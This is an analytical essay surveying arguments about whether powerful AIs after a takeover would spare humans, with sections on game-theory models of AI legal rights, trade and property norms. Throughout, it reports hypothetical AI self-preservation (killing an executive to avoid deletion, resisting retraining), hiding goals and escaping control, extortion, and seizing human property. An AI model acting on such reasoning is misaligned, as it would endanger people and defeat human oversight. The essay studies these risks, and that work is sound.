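Greenblatt gives three reasons why a small motive to spare humans might fail. An AI could be so impatient that a month's delay mattered greatly to it. Several AIs could be in an industrial race and unable to coordinate a slowdown. Or an AI might never get around to acting on the motive. Human organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, although Greenblatt thinks that AIs running a vast industrial project might do better.

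These estimates do not apply to AIs that place exactly zero weight on human survival. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die if such AIs had all the power and no outside incentive to keep people alive. The dispute is mostly about how likely exact indifference is. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10% to 15%, reasoning that people who could make AIs care about humans in the right way would probably have prevented a takeover. Christiano thinks slight concern could also arise by accident, because minds form preferences in messy ways. Experiments are unlikely to settle this soon, since a preference worth a billionth of an AI's resources would be almost impossible to detect in a test.

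An AI can also give human welfare no weight and still prefer that humans exist. It might want to study them, for example, or have a general habit of not interfering with creatures that were there before it. Such a preference is enough for the AI to give up a very small amount of resources to keep humans alive, but it does little to protect them from hunger or captivity. The opportunity-cost argument strictly applies only to AIs that have no reason to keep people alive, which is a stronger condition than not valuing human welfare.

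### Whether one AI could pay for everyone's safety

A world with many AIs is more likely to contain one that cares about humans. Suppose that one AI owns a thousandth of all resources and would give up a millionth of its share to save humanity. It could then spend a billionth of the total. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than that, so in theory this single AI could compensate all the others for leaving people alone. He also counts on possible trades with others, such as aliens that the AIs might meet later and that would give resources in exchange for finding humans alive.

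Carrying out the purchase would be harder. Greenblatt's billionth is a share of everything the AIs will eventually own, most of it far out in space, while the damage to the Earth would happen early. The caring AI would therefore have to promise part of the payment for later, and the others would accept that only if they expected contracts between AIs to last. It would also need an agreement with every AI able to ruin the atmosphere. Each could hold out for a higher price, and some might threaten people to get paid for stopping.

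Rivalry could greatly increase what an AI must give up to spare humans. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. If all the AIs slow down by a few days, they lose almost nothing as a group, but an AI that slows down alone during a war or a race may lose much of its share to the others. Suppose that each AI would lose a billionth of its future wealth in a joint pause, but a tenth if it paused alone. An AI willing to give up a millionth of that wealth for human survival would join the pause but would not pause alone.

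Having many AIs makes it more likely that one of them cares about people, but it can also make acting on that concern require too great a sacrifice. If the AIs agreed to slow down, the sacrifice would be smaller. They could reach such an agreement only if they were good at cooperating, and the same skill might help them act together against people.

### Concern for the wrong thing

In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast interview, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only a tiny bit about humanity to spare it. But he thinks making an AI care a tiny bit is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to a computer that runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 only occasionally, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11.

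*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, describes what could go wrong if AIs did care a little about people. An AI might preserve people but edit them to suit its other tastes, much as a human conservationist might remove parasites that cause agony from nature. It might grant every wish, including that of the first person to ask for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. It might decide that bodies take up too much matter and keep digitised brains in a simulation instead. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect most AIs would never care about people even this much.

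The examples show that caring about "humans" can mean many things, but some describe bad lives rather than extinction. In one, the AI builds people a small habitable world and satisfies their spite as well as their kindness. In another, it holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. People would survive in both, at least for a while, but they would have lost control of their future. Christiano has also answered that helpers who see that their help horrifies the recipients will usually try something else, and that noticing that people do not want to die does not require a complete theory of human values. This is a good reply if the AI cares about what people want, but not if it cares about human-shaped objects or some improved version of humanity.

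Even concern of the right kind might protect very little of what people have now. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a tiny motive to keep people alive could still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. If they agreed, it could instead scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, arguing that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity would have no reason to do it badly within the resources it set aside. The schoolteacher might then live comfortably, but she would have no house or shares of her own and would depend entirely on the AI continuing to want to keep her.

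## The case that trade and legal rights keep the peace

Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight allows an exception, because an AI has less reason to take something if taking it is difficult or risky. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that an AI that cared nothing for people would still leave them alone if it expected to gain more by trading with them than by using force. Trade that valuable requires contracts that courts will enforce, so they want the law to let AI systems make such contracts.

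### What AI systems can own and sign today

AI systems currently have no legal rights or duties, however capable they are. Suppose an AI promised to design a vaccine in return for a month of computing time. As Salib and Goldstein describe the law, the buyer could take the design and refuse to provide the computing time, and the AI would have no legal claim. If the buyer did provide it, the AI's owner could keep all of it, even after promising the AI a share.

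Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties of one's own. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny it to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would state that AI systems cannot own property. A company can still let an AI negotiate its purchases, but the contract belongs to the company.

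Nonhuman entities can be legal persons. Nearly every legal system lets corporations own property, make contracts and sue, and Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems the same basic rights.

### Why each side would attack

The table below shows the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein see under present law. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

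| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 2,000 between them, although they could have had 6,000.

Retraining an AI to pursue different goals counts as an attack here, because the AI then stops pursuing the goal it has now. Property law makes this kind of attack likely. An AI company gains by replacing a system whose goals differ from its own, but the danger of retaliation falls on everyone who might take its side, including governments. Neither party can safely stop at a limited attack. An AI that killed one executive to avoid deletion would soon face a much larger group of people, so it would have reason to disable all of them at once.

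Laws against violence would do little to change these payoffs, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

### Why a right not to be shut down would fail

One possible remedy is to forbid owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. Scholars concerned that AIs might suffer have suggested similar rights, and Salib and Goldstein examine whether such rights would also keep humans safe. Under this rule, a company could still make its AI work almost entirely for the company, so humans would choose between exploiting the AIs and ignoring them, while the AIs would choose between attacking and obeying.

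| | Humans exploit the AIs | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AIs, whatever the AIs do. Exploited AIs get 1,500 from obeying and only 1,000 from attacking, so they obey. But if humans left the AIs alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking rather than 3,000 by obeying, so humans are safe only while they exploit the AIs.

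The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The AIs obey only if they get more than 1,000 from obeying, and humans exploit only if they get more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. A one-sided attack in the original game leaves 5,000, which is enough. If a one-sided attack were more destructive and left only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, even though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

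Salib and Goldstein also object that the AIs would have little reason to believe the promise. Owners would lose whatever the right gives to their AIs, so they would be tempted to withdraw it when the loss grew large. An AI that expected this would attack before the right was withdrawn, and humans who understood the AI's reasoning would attack first.

The promise becomes even harder to believe as AIs grow more capable, because humans who expect to be overtaken by AIs have a reason to attack while they are still stronger. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

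### What contracts, property and lawsuits would add

A sale can leave both parties better off, so neither has to sacrifice anything to keep the arrangement going. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each have 1 unit of value before they trade and 3 after an honest sale. A party that takes the goods or the money and gives nothing in return ends up with 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Without a court, both do better by cheating, so they never trade. If a court makes cheaters pay compensation and legal costs, either side gets only 2 by cheating, which is less than the 3 from an honest sale.

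No court could enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other, because the winner of a war could destroy the court, and there might be nobody left to sue. The contracts that matter are therefore small ones that a court can enforce, such as an agreement to trade a vaccine design for computing time. Together, these contracts give each side a reason to preserve the other as a trading partner.

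Contracts would be worthless to an AI if its owner could confiscate what it earned, so AIs would also need property rights. They would need to be able to sue for harm too, because an offer from someone who may legally destroy you is closer to a threat. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the danger of confiscation with the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of the merchants it arrested and used those assets to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, because they lost whatever they had lent to a merchant once the Inquisition imprisoned him.

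They would withhold some other rights. An AI with a right to improve itself could quickly become so strong that it no longer benefits from peace. AIs with a right to copy themselves could become a vast population able to act together. A right to privacy would let AIs build up their abilities unseen, and wars are more likely when the parties misjudge each other's strength.

Repeated trade can earn each side more than attacking would. A one-sided attack brings the attacker 5,000, while a single sale brings each side only 3. But an attack ends the game, and the parties can keep making sales. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001.

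### How much future trade has to be worth

That count treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting would generally just require more sales. This is true only if the discounting is very mild, because discounted gains add up to a limited total even if trade lasts forever.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that the system running the valley's copper mine gains 1 unit in each round of trade with the local people, and that its discount factor is 0.99, meaning that it values a gain in the next round at 99% of the same gain now. Its trade is worth

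1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

If the system could seize what the people own and be left with 60 after its losses in the fight, it would do better to keep trading. But if people have less to sell and the gain from trade falls to 0.5 a round, trade is worth only 50, and the system does better by seizing the property. Trade is the better choice only when the gain is above 0.6 a round.

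In Salib and Goldstein's example, a gain of 3 a round outweighs 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. With a factor of 0.99, endless trade would be worth 300. How patient an AI must be depends on the length of a round. If the parties trade every day, an AI could value a gain one year away at about 80% of its present value and still keep the peace. If they trade once a year, it would have to value next year's gain almost as highly as today's. Trade therefore has to be frequent, and its gains have to be large compared with what an AI could take.

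The model also makes peace look more secure than it is by assuming that an attacker ends up with the same total however much it has already earned from trade. The article's appendix uses smaller numbers, where a one-sided attack brings 10 and each round of honest trade brings 4. Three rounds of trade bring 12, so neither side wants to attack. But an AI that had already spent the 8 it earned in the first two rounds on its goals would keep that benefit if it attacked in the third, and would finish with 18. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a note that cooperation depends on having no fixed last round.

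Trade with people might have no fixed last round, but the gains from it could still shrink. In the copper mine illustration, suppose that the gain starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% each round. The system would do best to trade for about 50 rounds, until the gain fell below 0.6, and then attack. People who could work this out would have a reason to strike first, and the system would have a reason to expect that. Peace could therefore break down while human labour was still useful, because both sides could foresee that it would stop being useful. How long human labour would be worth paying for depends largely on which resources limit the AIs.

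### Trust, and what human trade suggests

Even if both sides would gain more from trade than from war, each may attack because it fears that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but must settle for hares if either doubts the other. Mutual trade and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria.

The less each side trusts the other, the more trade must be worth to keep the peace. If one side thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade, it can expect 3,000 from attacking, the average of 1,000 and 5,000. Trading brings nothing if the other side attacks, so peaceful trade has to be worth more than 6,000 to be the better bet. That takes more than 2,000 sales, compared with 1,667 if the other side is certain to trade. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to grow far beyond this level, but they think law could also help by giving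 each side evidence of what the other intends. Granting rights would signal that humans planned to trade, and each honest sale would add to the evidence.

The case that trade keeps the peace draws on evidence from human societies. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and conflict between countries found that about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite.

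This evidence makes it plausible that trade reduces violence between groups that remain useful to each other. It is much weaker evidence about a case in which one group is becoming far more capable and may soon be able to replace the other. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and Salib and Goldstein themselves list the First World War among the conflicts that fear of a rising power may have caused.

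### Barnett's case for freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, drew on an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's article. He expected AIs with goals of their own to appear before any AI was strong enough to take over the world. Such an AI would be at the mercy of whoever controlled it, so it would have reason to hide its goals and try to escape. Controlling it would lead to an arms race, with humans watching for deception and AIs getting better at deceiving them. If the AI could legally own property and work for itself, it could pursue its goals openly.

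Barnett wanted to keep some control over AIs and would not grant every right an AI asked for. He also thought people would lose little under the policy if AIs turned out to share human goals, because the AIs could give their earnings to the people they wanted to help.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was like giving burglars money so that they would not need to pick locks. An AI that cares only about its own goals will look for ways to break the law, whatever the law allows. A paperclip maximizer could make more paperclips if it could own property, and more still if it could also secretly start a pandemic that helped its business and could not infect it. Byrnes imagined an AI that could double its expected wealth if the people mismanaging a joint project died, and that might kill them despite a 40% chance of getting caught.

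Barnett answered that peace depends more on incentives than on shared values. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that a deal could spare both sides the losses of war, so rational parties fight because they fail to reach one. Byrnes thought some of these deals would be extortion. An AI could demand money for not releasing a virus, then demand more five minutes later. As the AIs grew stronger, the deals could get worse for people, until the AIs offered them a painless death in return for not resisting. Fearon's argument does not rule this out, because even that deal would be better for both sides than a war.

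Barnett conceded that extortion might happen but expected humans to end up better off than if AIs had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. He also argued that as people lost influence, AIs would have less reason to harm them, just as few people today have reason to attack hunter-gatherers. This argument addresses fear as a motive for killing people, but hunter-gatherers have often lost their land to people who did not fear them. Barnett considered a similar objection, that wild animals die when people clear forests. He replied that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate agreements and might upgrade their own abilities.

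The two also disagreed about why human institutions work. Barnett thought societies had developed property and contract law by trial and error because these were useful, so AIs facing similar problems would adopt similar rules. Byrnes thought such rules last because almost everyone wants the approval of people they respect and will punish cheats even at some cost to themselves. He estimated that about 1% of people lack this motive. If more than 99% lacked it, he argued, police, judges and tax officials would also be looking for chances to cheat.

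Another reader pointed out that corporations and states are often ruthless, yet laws restrain much of their behaviour. Byrnes replied that humans still run them, and humans need breathable air. He added that AIs could all gain by agreeing to kill people and divide their property, and that he expected such capable AIs to succeed in reaching that agreement.

His objection is strongest against the claim that legal freedom would end deception. An AI with property may have more to lose, but it still gains from any crime it can hide. The objection is weaker against Salib and Goldstein, whose argument does not require honest AIs. It requires only that the AIs have something a court could take away, and that courts be reliable enough that cheating is not worth the risk.

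Buck Shlegeris, who with Greenblatt advocates research on AI control, shared most of Byrnes's doubts in a later comment on *Consider granting AIs freedom*. But he thought control and property rights could be combined, just as a bank pays its tellers and also has procedures to stop them from stealing. He would pay AIs for their work while preventing them from misusing the access that work gave them. He was unsure whether AI property rights would be good overall, but guessed that he would make them easier to obtain. He thought it quite possible that AI companies would instead use control to enslave AIs, but was willing to work on control anyway because he considered an AI takeover worse.

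Barnett replied that payment without legal rights would not persuade an AI to reveal its goals. He compared the AI to a human created in a laboratory by aliens, who promise to compensate him for admitting disloyalty, but only after freezing him for an unknown length of time. Shlegeris agreed that legal enforcement would make payment more credible, but he thought some risk would remain. Governments sometimes expropriate owners, and an AI known to have goals opposed to human ones would be an unpopular owner. The same doubt applies to Salib and Goldstein's contracts. A later parliament could cancel AI property rights just as it could cancel a right not to be shut down, although humans would lose more by cancelling property rights while trade was profitable.

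### How powerful the AIs can become

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs by how much they could achieve in a conflict. Humans can reliably control low-power AIs, so rights make little difference to safety there. High-power AIs could defeat humans while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing from trade, so rights make no difference there: "We are dead either way." Their argument applies to the wide range in between, where an AI has some chance of winning but a war would be damaging.

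They think this range extends very far. In their view, an AI would fall outside it only if it could win with almost no risk to itself, before people could destroy the resources it wanted, or if it were so free of constraints that it had no use for human work. This sets the bar for a dangerous AI too high. The system running the copper mine met neither condition. It would have suffered losses in an attack and still gained from trade, yet it preferred to seize 60 once future trade was worth only 50. Even combined, moderate losses from war and moderate gains from trade can be too small to keep the peace.

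Rights could also make matters worse. An AI of moderate power might trade peacefully, use its earnings to gain power, and attack when it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein respond that, without rights, an early war is practically certain in their model, so rights can delay a war but cannot make one more likely. That reply depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right model, and they admit others are possible. If humans and AIs would have left each other alone anyway, giving the AIs a way to grow rich could add to the danger.

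To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped an AI escape control, since it might do no immediate damage. Humans could also give AIs more to lose from war. An emergency system that crippled the production of advanced chips might badly hurt AIs while doing people little harm, and even an unreliable off-switch would make an attack riskier.

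### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have these rights before any of them reaches moderate power. Because people may not recognise that moment in advance, they would rather grant the rights too early than too late. Granting them early would also be stronger evidence that humans meant to cooperate, because humans would be sharing gains they could have kept by forcing weak AIs to work for them.

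The right to make contracts helps only AIs above some level of competence, because a party that makes foolish bargains is better off if it cannot make binding ones. Most American states let children cancel their contracts for this reason. AIs have made bad deals too, as when Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer a discount that the airline had not authorised. Salib and Goldstein also consider whether people would be unable to take the rights back once AIs had become part of everyday life. They expect that an attempted takeover would unite people against AI rights, though by then the AIs might own much of what people would need to respond.

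Their plan applies while humans still write the laws and run the courts. If AIs already held most of the power, the rights humans granted them would matter less than whether the AIs enforced contracts with humans. The model also treats the AIs as a single player, which would bear the whole loss if it destroyed its human trading partners. With many AIs, one could seize a town's property while others lost the town as a customer. Those others would have a reason to defend the town, but only up to the value of its business. The schoolteacher, for example, buys bread but sells no labour. If the system that runs the farm took her money and kept the bread, the other AIs would lose almost no trade by allowing it.

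## The case that AIs would respect human property even when human work is worthless

Assadi argues that if the other AIs in the valley let the farm system rob the schoolteacher, they would lose their confidence that nobody will take what they own, which is more valuable to them than her business. His argument covers people who do no work and live on rent and dividends, whereas Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs want to buy human labour.

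### Why nobody robs Alaska

The property in Alaska, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it, since they have enough votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of every right, and they would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that people elsewhere would fear losing their own property next. They would work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

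Assadi's evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government took over industry without paying for it, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. On the AXRP podcast, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy cannot account for the whole collapse. And the Bolsheviks robbed the people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas robbing people who produce nothing would do similar damage only if the producers thought they might be next.

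Assadi argues that humans have no instinctive attachment to property, so AIs would not differ from us by lacking one. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherer bands make a successful hunter hand over his kill. They ridicule and shun a hunter who refuses, and occasionally murder him. Large societies adopted secure property because it lets people make plans without fighting over everything, and AIs with different goals would face the same problem.

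### The law that robots use among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thought law mattered more than robots' values, and disagreed with experts at a workshop who accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Someone forced to emigrate, he wrote, would look for a country with work, cheap goods and little crime, rather than read surveys of what its people valued.

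Hanson compared choosing which robots to live among, once they were vastly more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect her property. He thought that if robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a very long time. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he also said it would be much easier to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties than to prove that no later generation of AIs could ever acquire bad values.

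*Prefer Law to Values* does not explain why robots would use the same law with humans as among themselves. A reply to Hanson, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, offers two reasons. First, law works because a large majority has committed itself to defending whoever is attacked, so anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit most of that majority before somebody reports the plot. Second, even AIs without empathy have reason to hesitate to join, because a group that has robbed one minority will find it easier to rob another, which might include them.

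According to the same essay, the main weakness is that the robbery looks like a special case if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. The survivors then have little reason to expect another. The essay therefore recommends having many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, and warns against giving humans and robots separate laws.

### How small the human share would have to be

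The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that humans hold a share *h* of all wealth and AIs hold the rest, 1 − *h*. By seizing the human share, the AIs would gain *h*. They would also raise by *q* the probability that the whole property system collapses, and a collapse would cost them a fraction *L* of their own wealth. Seizure does not pay if

*q* × *L* × (1 − *h*) > *h*.

Suppose *L* is one half and *q* is 2%. If humans own 0.5% of everything, the AIs would gain 0.5% by robbing them but have an expected loss of almost 1%, so they would leave the humans alone. If humans own 5%, the expected loss is about the same but the gain is ten times as large, so robbery would be profitable. The gain equals the expected loss when humans own just under 1%.

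A small share is therefore safer than a large one. Since neither *q* nor *L* can exceed 1, people who own half of everything can never rely on this protection alone, and today humans own practically everything. Assadi expects AIs to acquire most property peacefully, by earning high wages and investing them. There would be a risky period if AIs became able to seize property before they had much of their own to lose, which is a reason to let them start earning early.

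The protection could become very strong in the distant future. According to Yudkowsky, the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If human wealth were that small a share of the total, and *L* were still one half, a *q* of about one in a billion would be enough to protect it. But the AIs would have to leave people alone until then, including while the AI economy was still confined to the Earth and human land was a much larger share of what the AIs could use.

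The inequality also treats the AIs as a single decision-maker. Suppose that one AI owns 1% of all wealth and could seize a town worth 0.1%, with the same *q* and *L* as before. It would expect to lose 0.01% of all wealth, a tenth of what it gains, so it would seize the town if nobody stopped it. The other AIs together would expect to lose nearly 1% of all wealth, almost ten times what the town is worth, so they would have good reason to stop the seizure. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another in this way.

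The argument depends on *q*. If the AIs could rob humans without any AI becoming more worried about its own property, *q* would be close to zero, and so would the share that people could safely own.

### Other rules the AIs could settle on

Assadi considers three rival focal points. The first is property for a single dominant AI, which would have nobody else to reassure. He thinks this would require AI software to improve itself extremely fast, and he estimates the odds with a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. The model depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress explodes if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years. But chips and data were also growing in those years, and a sudden explosion would leave no time to make more chips,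 so he puts the chance of one at 5% to 10%.

He admits that property rights would help little in that case. If AIs get property rights, he puts the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or slavery at 5% to 10%, with much of it coming from that case. Without the rights, he guesses that the risk might be twice as high.

Another rule would give property only to those with superhuman skill at coordination. Assadi expects this skill to vary widely among AIs, so the less skilled ones would have the same reason as humans to resist the rule. His reply works only if the rule would exclude some of the AIs that others depend on.

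The remaining rule is that only AIs can own property. It threatens Assadi's argument the most because every AI would keep its property rights under it. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and that future alliances might include both humans and AIs. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would draw attention to the division between humans and AIs. Slave revolts in ancient Rome and Haiti led to the killing of free people regardless of what they had done, and AIs without rights would share a similar grievance.

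Granting AIs rights would remove a grievance, but they could still gain by taking human property. To agree on whose property to take, they would only need to be able to tell the owners apart, and few distinctions are easier to see than the one between humans and software. Mixed ownership would blur that distinction a little. If a schoolteacher and an AI both own shares in a power company, the AI might not want the company to delete any shareholder from its register. Her house would be easier to take because no AI owns part of it.

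### Owners who no longer work

Filan proposed that AIs could draw a different line, between those who do useful work and those who do none, and so rob idle humans while sparing every working AI. In reply, Assadi imagined three kinds of AI with different abilities. The weakest kind still has work, but better AIs will eventually replace it, and it will then live on its savings as humans do. If it had helped to establish that others may rob those who do no useful work, it would have put its own savings at risk.

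This reply assumes that AIs keep improving after humans are obsolete, and that older AIs cannot upgrade themselves. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too if AIs could be upgraded forever. Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to accept upgrades but did not design the human brain. The reply also assumes that AIs save for a long future. A paperclip maximizer that spends its wages on paperclips as it earns them has little to lose when it becomes obsolete.

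Some AIs might be confident that nothing would ever replace them. Filan imagined a case in which such AIs did 60% of all work, lesser AIs did 40% and humans did none. Assadi thought that robbing the humans could frighten the lesser AIs into striking or demanding higher pay. Filan pointed out that the top AIs could seize the lesser AIs' computers and run copies of themselves on them, whereas human conquerors can't fill seized land with copies of themselves. Assadi answered that AIs under threat could wreck their computers first. He added that small, cheap AIs may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so the top AIs would have to build replacements.

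These answers give the top AIs good reasons not to rob the lesser ones. But they also make it easier to rob humans, because the lesser AIs know they are worth keeping and so have less reason to be alarmed when humans are robbed. The argument therefore still depends on the lesser AIs fearing that they will become useless later.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property, but once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi called the possibility "somewhat concerning". He again answered that AIs might police one another, which would stop the first theft from becoming a precedent.

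### Ice cream sellers and conquered peoples

Assadi gives the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon has lawyers, software and management methods that he might not understand after ten years of lessons, yet it does not take his cart. So even a huge gap in sophistication need not lead to theft when both parties are subject to the same legal system. But Amazon does not write the law or command the police, and the people who do would be outraged if it robbed him. The example would be closer to a world run by AIs if Amazon and similar companies were also the voters, judges and army.

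In some historical cases, the stronger side did have that power. Assadi points out that conquerors rarely took everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad in India kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. The Mongols, according to their own chronicle, planned to kill the population of China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

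An essay from January 2026, *On Owning Galaxies*, uses the conquest of Mexico to argue the opposite. The Aztecs were very rich and militarily weaker, so the Spanish took their gold. The two accounts are compatible, since a conqueror can take a treasury and leave some noble families their estates. The spared groups were all useful to their conquerors. The Mongols wanted taxes from Chinese farmers, and Assadi himself says that the Spanish kept Aztec nobles because it made Mexico easier to run. These cases are good evidence that trade and usefulness protect the weak, but they provide little evidence about how people with nothing to offer would be treated.

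The treatment of the Cherokees is a better test. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in partly forced sales. Many Cherokees adopted modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with them and drove them west to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were costly.

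Breaking the treaties did destroy trust, as his theory predicts, but mainly among the other tribes, who could see that they were next. White Americans kept buying land and lending one another money because they were confident that only the tribes would lose their property, which corresponds to a small *q* in the illustration.

Filan also noticed that Jefferson's plan, the milder of the two, still took most of the land. Assadi agreed that the plan was economically rational but did not claim it was just. He accepted that humans who fought AIs might end up like the Cherokees, with something but less than they were owed. How bad that would be depends on whether those humans could feed themselves with what they had left.

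Assadi regards the colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything may have been profitable. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its small population gradually lost many of its tools and skills, although historians dispute how many. When British settlers arrived, they found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and removed the survivors to a penal settlement, where most of them died. Some people today descend from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

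Assadi sees two differences between first contact and the future he expects. The gap in technology at first contact was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. The gap between humans and AIs could also become enormous, so his argument depends mostly on the second difference. He concludes that humans are in more danger if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI develop slowly inside organisations that include both humans and AIs. He expects the slower path because AIs are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so the two will have to work together for a while.

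### Ants, pigs and hens

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often remark that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the usual explanation is broadly wrong, namely that ants have nothing people want and that people could take it if they did. As Assadi summarises her argument, ants could do valuable jobs such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but nobody can explain the job or the pay to them. AIs could explain such things to humans.

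Filan suspected that AIs might find humans almost as hard to deal with as humans find ants, because some future way of cooperating might be as far beyond people as a joint-stock company is beyond an ant. Assadi replied that an ice cream seller takes part in the commerce he understands and is left out of the rest. Both were discussing whether people could take part in a deal, though. Grace's point does not help someone who can understand a contract but has no useful work to offer.

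Pigs are a harder case. By Assadi's logic, humans should spare pigs in case AIs one day treat humans the way humans treat pigs, but people kill them without worrying about the example they set. Assadi told Filan that this is partly because animals do not follow a rule against killing, so they are not part of any mutual arrangement. He added that most people have never considered that something more powerful might come after them, whereas AIs would know from the start that better AIs were coming. Filan replied that most people who work on AI risk have certainly thought about this and still eat meat.

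In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans never respected the property of dodos, and that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. Similarly, AIs could consistently respect one another's property while ignoring human claims. An AI that took a house from a human would not look less trustworthy to the AIs it did business with, especially if they could check by inspecting its mind.

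The example of the hen shows that a society can have secure property and still exclude whole classes of creatures from owning it. It is a weaker guide to what happens when the excluded class already owns things. Humans, unlike hens, hold deeds that lenders accept as security for loans, so cancelling millions of those deeds would disrupt the AIs that had lent against them. However, the AIs could respond to that disruption by compensating the lenders and still evict the people.

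Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. They predict that humans would soon hold the real power, even if nobody can say when or how. The prediction is persuasive if the mice own nearly everything, but less so if they own one small field, because the humans would gain so little by taking it. The example therefore illustrates the danger of a period when people still own most of the world but can no longer defend it.

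### Taking property without breaking the law

AIs that governed could also take property by changing the rules for everyone, for example by taxing wealth heavily. *Dos Capital*, an essay sceptical that present property rights would last, describes such taxes as the "nice" way of not respecting private property. It notes that the post it is answering calls for them.

Suppose that a data centre would pay $200,000 a year for the schoolteacher's plot of land, and that the valley's AIs tax all land at 90% of what its most productive user would pay. She owes $180,000 a year and receives $60,000 in dividends, so she has to sell, and she gets little for the land because the buyer will owe the same tax. An AI that runs a data centre can afford the tax, so no working AI has cause to worry. A general tax can thus force humans off their land while sparing working AIs, without naming humans as an open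 attack on them would have to. The AIs with most reason to oppose it would be retired ones that owned land, so the argument again depends on how many such AIs there were.

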